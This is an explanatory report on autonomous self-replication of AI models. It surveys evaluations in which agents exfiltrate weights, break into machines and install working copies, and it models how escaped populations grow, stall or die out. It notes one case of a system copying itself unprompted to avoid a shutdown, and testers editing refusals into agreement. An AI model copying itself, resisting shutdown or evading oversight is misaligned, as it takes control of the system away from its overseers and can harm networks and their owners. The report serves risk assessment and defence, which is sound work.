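# Bounded or compounding harm from undetected autonomous replication in AI models

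## What autonomous replication is, and what it means to miss it

Autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) is the ability of an AI model to copy itself to new machines, obtain the money or computing power it needs, keep running, and adjust to obstacles without human help. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but no one has a comparable way to stop a model running on scattered machines that its owner cannot find. Developers such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, along with the UK government's AI Security Institute, therefore test models for this ability.

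A missed capability, or false negative, is an ability that a model has but that its developer's tests fail to find. How much a miss matters depends on whether escaped copies of the model multiply and become harder to stop, or remain a nuisance that ordinary security work can contain.

John von Neumann asked in the late 1940s whether a machine could reproduce itself, but the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" (ARA) dates from 2023. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues coined it in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) at METR, a research organisation then called ARC Evals. They treated a system as capable of ARA to the extent that it could do four things on its own: make money, for instance by freelance work or crime; turn money or other resources into computing power; install itself on new systems and improve itself; and recognise when a strategy was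 failing and adopt another. Under this definition, a model can have much of the ability without having all of it.

### What a copy consists of

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. GLM-5.2, a large model whose weights anyone can download, has 744 billion parameters (roughly, individual weights) and takes up more than a terabyte, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. A model with 14 billion parameters is small enough to run on a personal computer.

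A model's weights do nothing until a computer loads them into memory and uses them to compute the model's output. This process is called inference, and it usually runs on a graphics processor (GPU), a chip suited to this arithmetic. The output is only text, so a further program, which researchers call scaffolding or a harness, turns it into action. In the setup Kinniment and colleagues described, the program gave the model a goal and the types of action available. The model wrote its next action, the program executed it and added the result to the record, and the model then chose again using the longer record. A model joined to such software is an agent.

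*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) defines self-replication as creating a running, separate copy with the same functionality on a device the system can access. The copy must respond to instructions and keep running if the original stops, so moving the files is not enough. Equal functionality matters most for whether replication can continue, because a model installed without its agent software cannot make another copy.

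### Three events that share one name

News coverage and research papers use "self-replication" for events that differ a good deal in how hard they are to stop.

In the strict case, a model copies weights to a new machine and runs them there. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), written for the AI developer Anthropic, describes the weights as becoming part of the malware payload, the material that malicious software delivers to its target. After the transfer, the new copy no longer depends on the servers of the company that trained the model.

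An agent can also start more agents that call a company's model over the internet. Only the agent software moves, while inference stays on the company's machines. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* describes a version in which the agent steals people's credentials to get access to commercial models. Such agents could multiply quickly because they have little to transfer, but they depend on the company's servers. Pan and colleagues chose mainly downloadable models for their experiments because an agent that relied on an OpenAI model would stop, along with its replica, if OpenAI shut down the server behind that model.

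Finally, a model can write ordinary malware. A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without human input, and a worm written by a language model need not contain one. Without a model, it has only the methods that were in its code at release. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) points out that patching a fixed set of flaws has so far been enough to interrupt the spread of conventional worms, including WannaCry, which hit hundreds of thousands of systems in 2017. Conventional malware can run on varied hardware, but people have to adapt it. Michael Bailey, who studies botnets (networks of hijacked devices) at Georgia Tech, told Engadget (*What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*) that the Mirai botnet ran on several chip architectures and that each new one required human work. A worm that carries a model might adapt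 itself to new hardware without human help.

Experiments often fall between these cases. Palisade Research, a safety group in Berkeley, tested downloadable and commercial models. The Decoder reports that the downloadable models copied their own weights, while Claude and GPT, which cannot access theirs, installed the weights of a different model, Qwen. Tom's Hardware reports that in Anthropic's experiment, GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server and installed the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on each target. Installing a different model does not meet the definition that Pan and colleagues use. These experiments are better evidence about the skills that copying requires than about whether a lineage could continue, which depends on what the newly installed model can do.

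The number of copies also depends on what counts as a copy. In the worm that Guan and colleagues built, machines with a GPU received a full copy of the model, and weaker devices sent their queries to those machines. If a copy means one running instance with its own weights and software, that network has fewer copies than infected devices. The difference grows when a single copy is split across several devices.

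### The four parts of the ability

*RepliBench*, by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, breaks autonomous replication into parts that evaluators can test separately: obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out of their owner's systems, replicating onto new computing power, and persisting there for long periods. Obtaining resources can require passing businesses' customer identity checks. Getting the weights out requires defeating the security that protects them. Replicating onto new computing power is mostly technical work, and persisting there requires a setup that survives faults and restarts.

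This list differs from METR's in one important way. Kinniment and colleagues deliberately did not require the ability to obtain weights in their threshold. They wanted the result to remain meaningful if a person had leaked or stolen the weights, in which case the model would not need to break out. Black and colleagues included that step, which suits the question of whether a model could leave by its own efforts.

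A model acting entirely alone needs all four parts to replicate, but with outside help it may not. A thief can supply the weights, a criminal can supply the money, and a model that runs on hijacked machines has less need to pay for computing power. Black and colleagues expected that the full ability could emerge through either better models or human assistance. A model that fails one part in a test may therefore still replicate if somebody else provides that part.

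### How tests miss the ability

Every evaluation result applies to a model combined with particular software and tools and given a limited number of attempts. Kinniment and colleagues wrote that their own tests "do not upper-bound the risk" from a model. Additional training, better agent software, or tools that somebody builds later for unrelated reasons could produce a more capable agent from the same base model. They recommended that assessors consider the most powerful agent anyone might make from a model, which requires forecasting as well as measurement.

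Good test design can narrow the uncertainty. METR's team chose twelve tasks that they judged easier than full ARA, because a system that fails the easier tasks is probably not close to ARA. The 2023 agents completed only the simplest of them. The team concluded that those agents were far from ARA but did not rule it out for agents of the near future.

Small models offer a plausible example of a miss. Guan and colleagues say that earlier evaluations had dismissed models that fit on a single GPU as too weak to pose a serious threat of autonomous replication. They think these models reason well enough and mainly lack technical knowledge. They built agent software that supplied relevant information at each stage, and the system spread through a test network that they had seeded with common weaknesses. This required no change to the models' weights, although the people who engineered the software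 deserve some of the credit.

Pan and colleagues similarly criticise OpenAI and Google DeepMind for releasing too little detail about the agent software in their tests, and they report self-replication by models that rank below the ones those companies had cleared. This does not establish that either company missed anything. Pan and colleagues did not test the companies' models, and their task ran in containers (isolated software environments) on a physical server, with no need to earn money or to extract weights from a guarded data centre. They did show that different software and a different task can produce a worrying result where an earlier test was reassuring.

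### From a missed test to harm

A missed capability harms nobody by itself. Several further things have to happen, in order:

1. The developer's tests miss the ability.
2. The developer releases the model, or uses it internally, with safeguards too weak for what it can do.
3. Something starts the copying.
4. The copies survive long enough, and in sufficient numbers, to do damage.

The third step can begin with the model copying itself unprompted, a user instructing it to, or a thief taking the weights and running them elsewhere. Most experiments provide little evidence about the first case, because they measure what a model can do, not what it tends to do. Palisade told its agents to replicate. When METR's agents refused a task, the overseers edited the refusal into agreement and let the run continue. Pan and colleagues do report cases in which a system copied itself without an explicit instruction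 after finding signs of an impending shutdown during another task, but they had built that scenario to see whether it would happen.

Criminals can direct a model to replicate even if it has no inclination to do so. The experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried more about people using agents to automate known hacking methods than about models acting alone. If a test misses the ability to replicate, a rogue model's replication differs from a criminal's mostly in how it starts. The copies face the same costs and attempts at removal in both cases, though a human operator can step in when the model gets stuck.

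Each step gives defenders a chance to break the sequence, but a low success rate can still mean a high risk if there are many attempts. If one attempt in a thousand produces a surviving copy, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in a thousand attempts is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent. A developer may run a test only ten times, while many people may try to make a widely available model replicate.

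### Closed and open weights

The second step is reversible for some models and permanent for others. With closed weights, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access to the model's output. Discovering a missed capability after release is worse than discovering it before, but still useful, because the developer can watch for misuse, add safeguards, cut off particular customers, or withdraw the model.

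Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and a developer that later publishes a safer version cannot make people delete the old one. Guan and colleagues ran their worm on an open-weight model partly to show that no vendor could have monitored it or revoked its access, because it called no vendor's service. Getting the weights out, one of the four parts in RepliBench, is not an obstacle when the weights are already public. Refusals trained into the model are also less dependable, because people who have the weights can train it further.

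Theft puts a closed model partly in the same position as an open-weight model. The developer can still shut down its own service, but not the stolen copy. In practice, the difference is that fewer people may hold the weights, perhaps one criminal group instead of everyone with enough storage.

### Bounded and compounding harm

Harm is bounded if its total stays limited even when detection comes late. Copies might run out of money, lose machines faster than they gain new ones, or settle at a number too small to matter. Harm is compounding if it makes further harm easier, so each additional week of delay adds more harm than the week before. A fixed population of copies that commits the same amount of fraud every week does more total damage the longer it lasts, but the harm doesn't compound, because the copies do no more damage in the fifth week than in the first. If the population doubles weekly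 and each copy does equal damage, the copies do sixteen times as much damage in the fifth week as in the first.

The most familiar way for harm to compound is through growth in the number of copies. Kinniment and colleagues imagined copies that spend their earnings on running more copies, and warned that even crude activities such as blackmail could become serious at that scale.

Copies can also become more capable. They might write better agent software for themselves, undergo further training or, in the extreme case, train more advanced successors. Modest improvement doesn't require changing the weights. In Anthropic's study, according to the Bulgarian newspaper article *AI може да се научи да се разпространява без човешка намеса* (24 Chasa), success rose from 45 per cent to between 61 and 84 per cent when researchers gave new instances their predecessors' records. This shows that experience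 can pass from one copy to another, but not that the gains continue generation after generation, as sustained compounding would require.

The last way harm can compound is that defenders lose ways to stop the copies. A hosting company can stop a single copy on a rented server by closing the account. Guan and colleagues observed that their worm ran its model on many infected hosts, so there was no single point of control that defenders could remove to halt the spread. Harm can compound this way even while the number of copies holds steady, if the copies move from places where defenders can act quickly to places where they cannot.

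These routes can also interfere with each other. More capable models tend to be larger, and larger models take longer to send and are easier to notice in transit. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, doubts that anyone could push 100 gigabytes through a company's network at every new infection without being noticed. Anthropic's researchers also expect a trade-off between stealth and speed, TechRadar reports, so a population that copies itself faster may also lose copies faster.

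## When a population of copies grows, stalls or dies out

If copies that spread faster also get caught sooner, the speed of copying can't settle how large a population becomes. The outcome depends on two rates. Let b be the number of working copies that each existing copy produces per day, and let d be the rate at which copies disappear, because a hosting company closes an account, say, or a machine breaks. A new copy counts towards b only if it runs and can make further copies itself. The growth rate is then

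r = b − d

and a population that starts with N₀ copies has, on average, N₀e^(rt) copies after t days. If r is positive, the population doubles every ln 2 / r days, where ln 2 is about 0.69. If r is negative, the population shrinks along the same kind of curve. Mathematicians call this a linear birth-death process, and *Extinction times for a birth-death process with weak competition* (2012) gives the same formula for its average.

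Suppose, for illustration, that each copy produces 0.20 new copies a day, or one every five days, and that d is 0.10, so a copy lasts ten days on average. Then r is 0.10 and the population doubles about every 7 days. If defenders take 60 days to notice, they face e^6, or about 400, times as many copies as at the start.

### Luck at small numbers

An average hides a good deal when there are few copies. The first copy may disappear before it makes a second, and then there is no population to grow. *Some stochastic models for structured populations* (2015) gives the standard result: if b is no greater than d, extinction is certain, and if b exceeds d, a population that starts from n copies dies out with probability

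(d/b)^n

In the invented example d/b is one half, so a single copy dies out half the time even though the population grows on average, while ten copies die out about 0.1 per cent of the time. Most extinctions happen early. The formula in *Population models at stochastic times* (2014) for extinction by a given day gives about a third of single-copy escapes ending within a week and about 49 per cent within a month. After 60 days the average is about 400 copies per escape if those that died out are included, and about 800 among the surviving half.

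Early chance also affects how far computer worms spread. In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003) simulated a worm 100 times under identical conditions. After four hours it had infected 55 per cent of vulnerable machines on average, but at least 80 per cent in the worst 5 per cent of runs, because in some runs it happened to find victims quickly at the start. They advised against designing defences for the average outbreak, since those defences would regularly fail.

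The reverse case is more comforting. Raise d to 0.25 in the example and leave b alone, so that r is −0.05. A population of 100 copies now shrinks towards nothing, and the total time that its members spend running is

N₀/(d − b) = 100/0.05 = 2,000 copy-days

where one copy-day is one copy running for one day. The copies don't stop reproducing. Each lasts four days on average and leaves 0.8 successors, so the original 100 grow to 500 copies over the whole episode, but the line still ends.

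Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi (2005), in *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms*, used this threshold to design a defence. A worm is certain to die out if and only if each infected machine infects, on average, no more than one other. Code Red infected about 360,000 web servers in July 2001. They calculated that if every machine had been limited to contacting 10,000 different addresses over a period of weeks, each infected machine would have infected about 0.84 others on average, and with 99 per cent probability the worm would have reached fewer than 360 machines in all. The defence could work without anyone finding the infected machines or stopping every infection, as long as it pushed the average below one.

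### Where the copying rate comes from

For copies that pay their own way, b follows from a simple budget. If a copy earns e a day, costs c a day to run, and needs p to set up another copy, then

b = (e − c)/p

Suppose a copy earns $15 a day, spends $10 a day on computing power and needs $25 to start another copy. Its surplus of $5 a day pays for a new copy every five days, which gives the b of 0.20 used above. These figures, like the others, are invented, and what models can actually earn would have to be measured.

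The population grows only if b exceeds d, which means e must be greater than c + dp. Copies must therefore earn enough to cover both their running costs and the replacement of lost copies. With d at 0.10, break-even is $12.50 a day, of which $10 covers running costs. Equivalently, a copy has to pay for its successor, which takes 5 days here, before its own expected life of 10 days runs out.

The result is fragile because the margins are thin. If earnings fall by a fifth, from $15 to $12 a day, b drops to 0.08 and the population shrinks. It also shrinks if the copies spend more than half of their surplus on something other than copying. If earnings instead rise by a fifth, to $18 a day, b is 0.32 and the doubling time falls from 7 days to about 3. A modest gain in skill can therefore take a model from failure to rapid growth, which is one reason a missed capability could matter more than the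 size of the test error suggests.

The formula stops applying when e is below c, where it would give a negative number of successors. Copies that can't pay their bills shut down, which adds to d. The formula also needs reinterpreting for hijacked machines. There, c is close to zero because somebody else pays for the electricity, p is mostly the effort of breaking in, and b depends on how many vulnerable machines remain.

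### The ceiling

No population can grow exponentially for long. Ten copies growing at the invented rate would number about 70 quadrillion after a year, far more than all the computers in existence. Vulnerable machines run out, or too many copies compete for the same paid work and push e down. The usual way to represent this is the logistic equation,

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

where N is the number of copies and K is the ceiling. While N is small the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. As N approaches K, growth falls to zero.

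Fast growth doesn't remove the limit on population size. Slammer, a worm that attacked database servers in January 2003, doubled every 8.5 seconds at first and infected 75,000 machines in under half an hour, according to *Global Spread of Infectious Diseases*, but its growth still followed the typical logistic curve. The invented example, starting with ten copies and with K set at 10,000, gives the following numbers.

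| Day | Copies, no ceiling | Copies, ceiling of 10,000 | Copy-days so far, with ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 60 | 4,034 | 2,877 | 34,000 |
| 120 | 1.6 million | 9,939 | 510,000 |
| 180 | 657 million | just under 10,000 | 1.1 million |

Delaying detection from day 120 to day 180 multiplies the population by 400 if it has no ceiling, but adds about 60 copies if it does.

A higher ceiling gives defenders little extra time. *Peer to Peer Networks for Defense Against Internet Worms* derives the general result that a worm's time to significant spread grows only with the logarithm of the number of machines. Here, with K at 10,000, the population reaches half its ceiling on day 69. Raising K tenfold to 100,000 delays that by 23 days, to day 92. Halving r instead, with K still at 10,000, delays it to day 138.

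Takedown can lower the size at which the population settles as well as its growth rate. Suppose there are 20,000 usable machines and an attempt to copy fails if it lands on one already taken. When half are taken, b in effect falls from 0.20 to 0.10, which equals d, so the population settles at 10,000. If defenders raise d to 0.15, it settles at 5,000. Takedown therefore helps even if r stays above zero, though the remaining copies will refill any machines that defenders clean but leave vulnerable.

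### What a delay costs

The simplest measure of harm is

H = h × A

where h is the harm that one copy does in a day and A is the number of copy-days accumulated. Suppose defenders detect the population on day T and then raise d enough for it to shrink at a rate s. While the ceiling is still far off, the total is

H = hN₀ [(e^(rT) − 1)/r + e^(rT)/s]

The first term is the harm before detection, and the second is the harm during the clean-up. Starting from ten copies, with d raised to 0.25 on detection (so that s is 0.05), the total is 200 copy-days if detection is immediate and about 121,000 if it happens on day 60. Two-thirds of that larger total comes after detection. Each further week of delay roughly doubles the total, so the harm compounds.

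Once the population reaches its ceiling, K, each further day of delay adds the same harm, h × K, so the harm no longer compounds. However late the clean-up begins, it adds at most K/s copy-days, which is 200,000 here.

Exponential growth can therefore end in bounded harm. In the example, growth lasts about ten weeks, and a full year without detection produces roughly 3 million copy-days. If each copy does $1 of damage a day, perhaps by sending spam, the total is $3 million, which is small by the standards of computer crime. At $10,000 a day, the total is $30 billion. The ceiling limits the harm per day in both cases, but that limit can be high, and the total stays bounded only if something eventually ends the population. *Extinction times for a birth-death process with weak competition* shows that crowding makes extinction by chance certain in principle, but with thousands of copies it would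 take immensely long.

The expression also treats h as fixed. If copies become more capable after the population reaches its ceiling, h rises and the harm still compounds. The expression suits rare disasters less well than fraud or spam, but copy-days remain a reasonable measure of exposure. If each copy-day had a one-in-ten-million chance of a serious accident, the chance of at least one over a year of the example would be about 26 per cent.

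### Growing in number while losing share

A population of copies can grow and still shrink relative to the AI systems that people control. Suppose the population grows at a rate r, the total computing power used for AI grows at a rate g, and each copy uses a fixed amount. The copies' share of the total then changes at the rate r − g, so it rises only if r exceeds g.

Suppose that total AI compute doubles every year, which makes g about 0.0019 a day. A population growing at 0.10 a day doubles its share of that compute in about a week. Once it reaches its ceiling, r is zero and its share halves every year, even if defenders never remove a copy. A population that grew by 50 per cent a year would lose a quarter of its share annually. Copies could offset some of this loss by moving to better hardware, since their share depends on the growth of their combined compute. But a population has to keep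 raising its ceiling to maintain its share.

### Rates that change

The analysis so far assumes that b and d stay constant apart from crowding, but they changed during Code Red, the best-studied worm outbreak. Early analysts fitted a logistic curve to the outbreak and concluded that the worm had infected almost every vulnerable server online by 19:00 UTC on 19 July 2001. Zou, Gong and Towsley (2002), in *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, put the figure at about 60 per cent. Their model accounted for people cleaning, patching and disconnecting machines as they learned of the worm, and for the worm's traffic overloading some routers, which slowed its spread. More than 150,000 of some 350,000 infected machines had become inactive before midnight, when the worm was programmed to stop spreading. The revised equations reproduced this decline in activity during the last hours of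 the day, which the constant-rate curve could not.

A constant-rate forecast could overestimate or underestimate the spread of AI copies, because copies that learn from failed attempts might raise b while defenders raise d. Zou and colleagues conclude that constant-rate equations will always overestimate a worm's spread, but that is probably too strong for AI copies. They chose their parameters to fit an outbreak that had already happened, and Code Red was a fixed program that could not get better at spreading.

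When rates vary, their order matters too. *Multiscale Modelling of Birth-Death Processes* (2026) calculates the chance of extinction by working backwards through the changing rates. In the invented example, suppose one copy faces 30 ordinary days (d = 0.10) and 10 days of heavy takedown (d = 0.30). The average population on day 40 is the same whichever period comes first, but the method gives about a 55 per cent chance that the line has died out by then if the heavy takedown comes last, and about 89 per cent if it comes first. Brief pressure is therefore more likely to eliminate the line when there are only a handful of copies than a month later. A missed capability makes early pressure less likely because nobody is looking for the copies.

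### Copies that fail together or help each other

The formula (d/b)^n assumes that each copy survives or dies independently, which is doubtful for identical software. Moore and colleagues note that defenders who filter network traffic need only one signature, a recognisable pattern in the worm's data, to block any number of instances of the same worm, provided that it doesn't vary its form. Ten copies that all rent from one company or rely on one flaw behave more like one copy than ten. If one action has a 5 per cent chance of removing all of them, the population's chance of dying out is about 5 per cent rather than 0.1 per cent.

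Cooperation can make larger populations more likely to grow. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) compares agents that try to add new members separately with agents that pool their efforts. When agents work separately, the population's size doesn't affect whether it grows, because additions and losses rise in proportion. If agents share discoveries, larger groups succeed more often, and there can be a critical size below which a population shrinks and above which it grows. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect.

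In their illustration, a developer tests groups of up to 16 agents. An attempt by 16 succeeds 10 per cent of the time, and growth requires 20 per cent, so the tested population would shrink. If, as they assume, each doubling of the group cuts the chance of failure by about 2.4 per cent of its value, the population starts to grow once it exceeds about 463 agents, even though no individual agent has improved, and a test on a small group would not reveal this.

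The threshold of 463 depends heavily on the assumed benefit of cooperation. Halving the parameter that controls this benefit raises the threshold to more than 13,000, and doubling it lowers the threshold to about 86. Crawley and Tanaka call their theory a toy and don't claim that any current population is near such a point. They also assume that resources don't become scarce and that larger groups are no easier to detect, both of which favour growth. Their stronger point is that data on large groups is missing. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, but its published results for groups on cybersecurity tasks stop at 16 agents. If a threshold exists, it also helps defenders, who would only have to push the population below it to expect a decline.

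A population can also persist because new escapes keep adding to it. Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, proves that unauthorised copies can increase without limit even when each leaves fewer than one successor on average, if an expanding authorised population keeps producing more of them. In the continuous version, with b at 0.20 and d at 0.25, 5 new escapes a day sustain a population of 5/0.05, or 100 copies, indefinitely. If the supply grows, so does the population. The 2,000 copy-days calculated earlier apply to a single release. Continuing supply matters most directly for open-weight models, because people can keep launching copies long after the first batch has gone.

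Cadotte also shows mathematically that two kinds of copy that would each decline alone can grow together, and that alternating between two controls can produce growth even though either one, kept in place, would wipe the population out. For example, under one policy each copy on a rented server might place two successors on household devices, while copies on household devices leave none. Under a second policy, each copy on a household device might place two successors on rented servers, while copies on servers leave none. Either policy on its own wipes out the population within two generations, but switching between them at the wrong moments doubles it every generation. These are proofs about possible populations, and nobody has observed one that behaves this way, but they are a reason to be careful about combining the results of separate tests of separate defences.

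### Defenders who learn

A constant d also implies that defenders never get better at removing copies. In practice they learn, which can shrink K as well as raise d, because a patched machine is no longer available to any copy. When Code Red became active again on 1 August 2001, it did much less damage than in July. By then, Zou and colleagues report, users had downloaded Microsoft's patch more than a million times.

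How much this helps depends on the doubling time. According to Moore and colleagues, the Code Red worm did most of its spreading within fourteen hours, but it took sixteen days to remove the flaw it exploited from most machines, and thousands still had the flaw six weeks later. They concluded that containing such a worm would require an automatic response within minutes. The invented population, which doubles weekly, would grow only about fivefold in sixteen days. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that Anthropic expects self-replicating AI on household devices to spread slowly, which would put it closer to the weekly case than to Slammer. No single shutdown could stop such a population, so defenders would have to apply what they learned device by device, while the copies on devices they had not yet reached kept learning too.

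## How well models copy themselves in tests

The growth rate depends on how many working copies each existing copy produces. Laboratory tests measure how often an attempt to copy succeeds, which is one factor in that number. In METR's 2023 tests, no agent completed a task that involved copying. In a May 2026 test, the strongest model broke into a prepared machine and got a language model running there in 81 per cent of the attempts it did not refuse. Better models explain part of that rise, but the tasks also changed, so the two results are not directly comparable.

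### The first tests

Kinniment and colleagues gave four agents, three built on versions of GPT-4 and one on Claude, a single attempt at each of twelve tasks. Of the 48 runs, nine succeeded and three partly succeeded. All nine successes were on four easy tasks, such as finding a password in a file system or looking up a figure on Wikipedia. Three of the harder tasks required skills needed for copying: installing a small open model on a rented server, writing a new agent, and making an agent restart automatically after a crash. No agent completed any of these three. The best result was a rented server that held the right code but no working model. On the restart task, one agent issued a command that would have killed the program it was supposed to keep alive if that program had been running on the machine.

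A year later, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) at Fudan University in Shanghai reported much higher success rates in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They instructed two open-weight models to replicate themselves "as a running instance on the local device" and ran ten trials with each. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B succeeded in five and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B in nine. With so few trials, the 95 per cent confidence intervals are wide, at about 24 to 76 per cent for Llama and 60 to 98 per cent for Qwen.

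The task was also much narrower than METR's idea of ARA. The copy only had to run on the same computer, which had eight powerful GPUs, so the agent did not have to get into another machine, pay for one or stay hidden. Even so, in three trials Llama never found a way to copy itself. In one of the failed trials, the agent shut down its own model in response to a suspected conflict between programs, which ended the run.

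In their 2025 follow-up, Pan and colleagues tested 32 models, again with ten trials each. This time the agent had to log in to a separate target, find out which software was missing and install it before starting the copy. Eleven models succeeded. The success rate rose from 10 per cent for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70 per cent for one with 123 billion, and no model with an average below 39 on LiveBench, a public test of general ability, succeeded. If copying onto an accessible machine mostly takes general competence, developers should expect the ability to emerge with ordinary improvements, even if no one trains for it.

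### Testing the parts separately

Black and colleagues used RepliBench to test the components of copying, whereas the Fudan group tested the whole process. They ran five leading models on its 86 tasks, which are grouped into 20 families. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the families, and on 9 when they counted only the hardest version of each.

Those scores use a measure called pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds on 7 per cent of independent attempts at a single task has a pass@10 of about 50 per cent on that task. Pass@10 is therefore a sensible measure of whether a model has an ability, but a poor guide to how reliably the model could use it.

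The models were good at tasks with a well-defined interface, such as setting up a rented server, and could copy weights out past simple security. They failed the identity check completely and struggled with more realistic weight security and with deployments that had to keep running. Black and colleagues concluded that none of the five models posed a credible threat of self-replication.

The scores then rose quickly. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers 11 of the 20 RepliBench families. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60 per cent. These rates are averages over repeated attempts, a stricter measure than pass@10.

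AISI nevertheless judged that the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. The tasks are simplified versions of real ones, and a model replicating across the internet would have to complete many actions in sequence without anyone noticing. The models did best at getting money and computing power, and worst at installing themselves on new machines and staying there.

That last finding seems to conflict with the Fudan results, where much weaker models regularly installed copies of themselves. The most likely explanation is that the RepliBench tasks are harder. Pan and colleagues asked for one working copy on a machine that the agent could already reach. In one family of RepliBench tasks, an agent must deploy copies across a network, and a copy must then show that it can do the same. In another, the agent must write software to coordinate many machines.

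### Breaking in and copying in one run

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026), a study at Shanghai AI Laboratory, assessed several kinds of risk in 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For self-replication, it added a scenario in which resources are scarce and the agent faces a persistent threat of termination. The results reflect what a model does under pressure as well as what it is able to do, so they are not comparable with success rates from trials in which researchers simply order the model to copy itself.

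Palisade Research tested agents without assuming that they already had access to their target. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told agents to break into a web application, take control of the machine behind it, and install a language model and its agent software there. A run succeeded if the installed model answered requests. The Qwen models copied themselves, while Claude and GPT installed Qwen3.5-122B, a package of about 119 gigabytes.

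| Model | Weights copied | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate, refusals excluded | Success rate, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Nov 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Feb 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (Aug 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
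| GPT-5.1 (Nov 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (Mar 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | its own | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | its own | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | its own | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

Excluding refusals makes sense for measuring ability, and it matters most for GPT-5.4, which refused more than half of its runs.

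Air and colleagues stress that Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on a single GPU, matched GPT-5.4's 33 per cent success rate, but differences in the test setup weaken the comparison. GPT-5.4 had to install a much larger model, used different agent software, and did the whole job in one session, while the Qwen agent handed the copying to a second agent with a fresh memory. The samples are also small, with intervals of roughly 20 to 50 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 22 to 47 per cent for Qwen. The result does show that a small downloadable model can complete the whole sequence fairly often when the target is easy.

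Almost the whole rise within the Claude family, from 6 to 81 per cent, came from installing the model properly after breaking in. Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 of its runs, Opus 4.5 in all 37 that it did not refuse, and Opus 4.6 in 35 of 36, so hacking success did not improve between May 2025 and February 2026. The earlier models failed at later stages. Opus 4 moved the weights across in only eight runs, while Opus 4.5 moved them in 32 but got an answer from the new model in only six.

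Palisade also tested whether copies could make further copies. In the first version, the researchers saved a machine that Qwen3.5-122B had taken over and used it to attack a new target. The success rate fell from 19 per cent at the first step to 9 per cent at the second and 6 per cent at the third. The target at each step had a different weakness, so the decline may reflect harder targets as much as worse copies. In the second version, after one instruction, Qwen3.6-27B spread through three further machines, in the United States, Finland and India, in 2 hours 41 minutes without human help. Air and colleagues stopped it there. They describe one completed chain and give no success rate for chains of this kind.

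### What security specialists object to

Each Palisade target had one planted weakness that was easy to exploit. The targets lacked the firewalls, intrusion detection and other defences that a company would normally have, and they stored login details for the underlying machine in places where real applications rarely keep them. Air and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that their contribution is the copying that follows a break-in, and that other research is tracking hacking ability. That is a fair defence, but the 81 per cent rate still applies only to machines that researchers had prepared to be broken into.

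The other objection is that the transfer is conspicuous. Jamieson O'Reilly doubts that 100 gigabytes could move through a company's network unnoticed, and this package is 119 gigabytes. Sending it takes about 16 minutes at a gigabit per second and more than two and a half hours at a tenth of that speed. Air and colleagues agree that the traffic and the sudden GPU use would be visible. They argue that both are routine at organisations that work with AI, and that a copy takes 30 to 60 minutes to make, while companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion. But the 10-day figure is for intrusions in general, many of which are less noticeable than this. The objection is strongest for ordinary office networks and weaker for the data centres and research clusters where suitable GPUs are common.

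### A worm on a test network

Guan and colleagues tested their worm on a whole network, a simulated company with 33 machines, five of which they designated as having GPUs. They released it 15 times, for seven days each. On average, the worm took administrator control of 23 machines and started a working agent on 20. The average run reached about five generations, and the longest lineages reached seven.

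Individual attempts were much less reliable than those totals suggest. The agent correctly identified a machine's weakness in 82 per cent of attempts and gained administrator control in 44 per cent. Once it had control, it installed itself 88 per cent of the time, using installation tools that the researchers had written because it kept making errors without them. In the main runs, every copy used a model running on a shared pool of GPUs outside the simulated company, so installation covered the agent software but not the model. Guan and colleagues separately tested the full operation, including setting up the model on the new machine's own GPU, and it succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8 per cent).

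The shape of the growth curve is better evidence about compounding than the final count of infected machines. Guan and colleagues report that growth was roughly linear at first and then slowed, with half the network infected after about five days, or around three new machines a day. Under exponential growth, each generation would have added more machines per day than the last. However, a network of 33 machines runs out of easy targets quickly, and the copies may have been competing for a fixed supply of GPUs, so the result neither demonstrates nor rules out exponential spread on a larger network.

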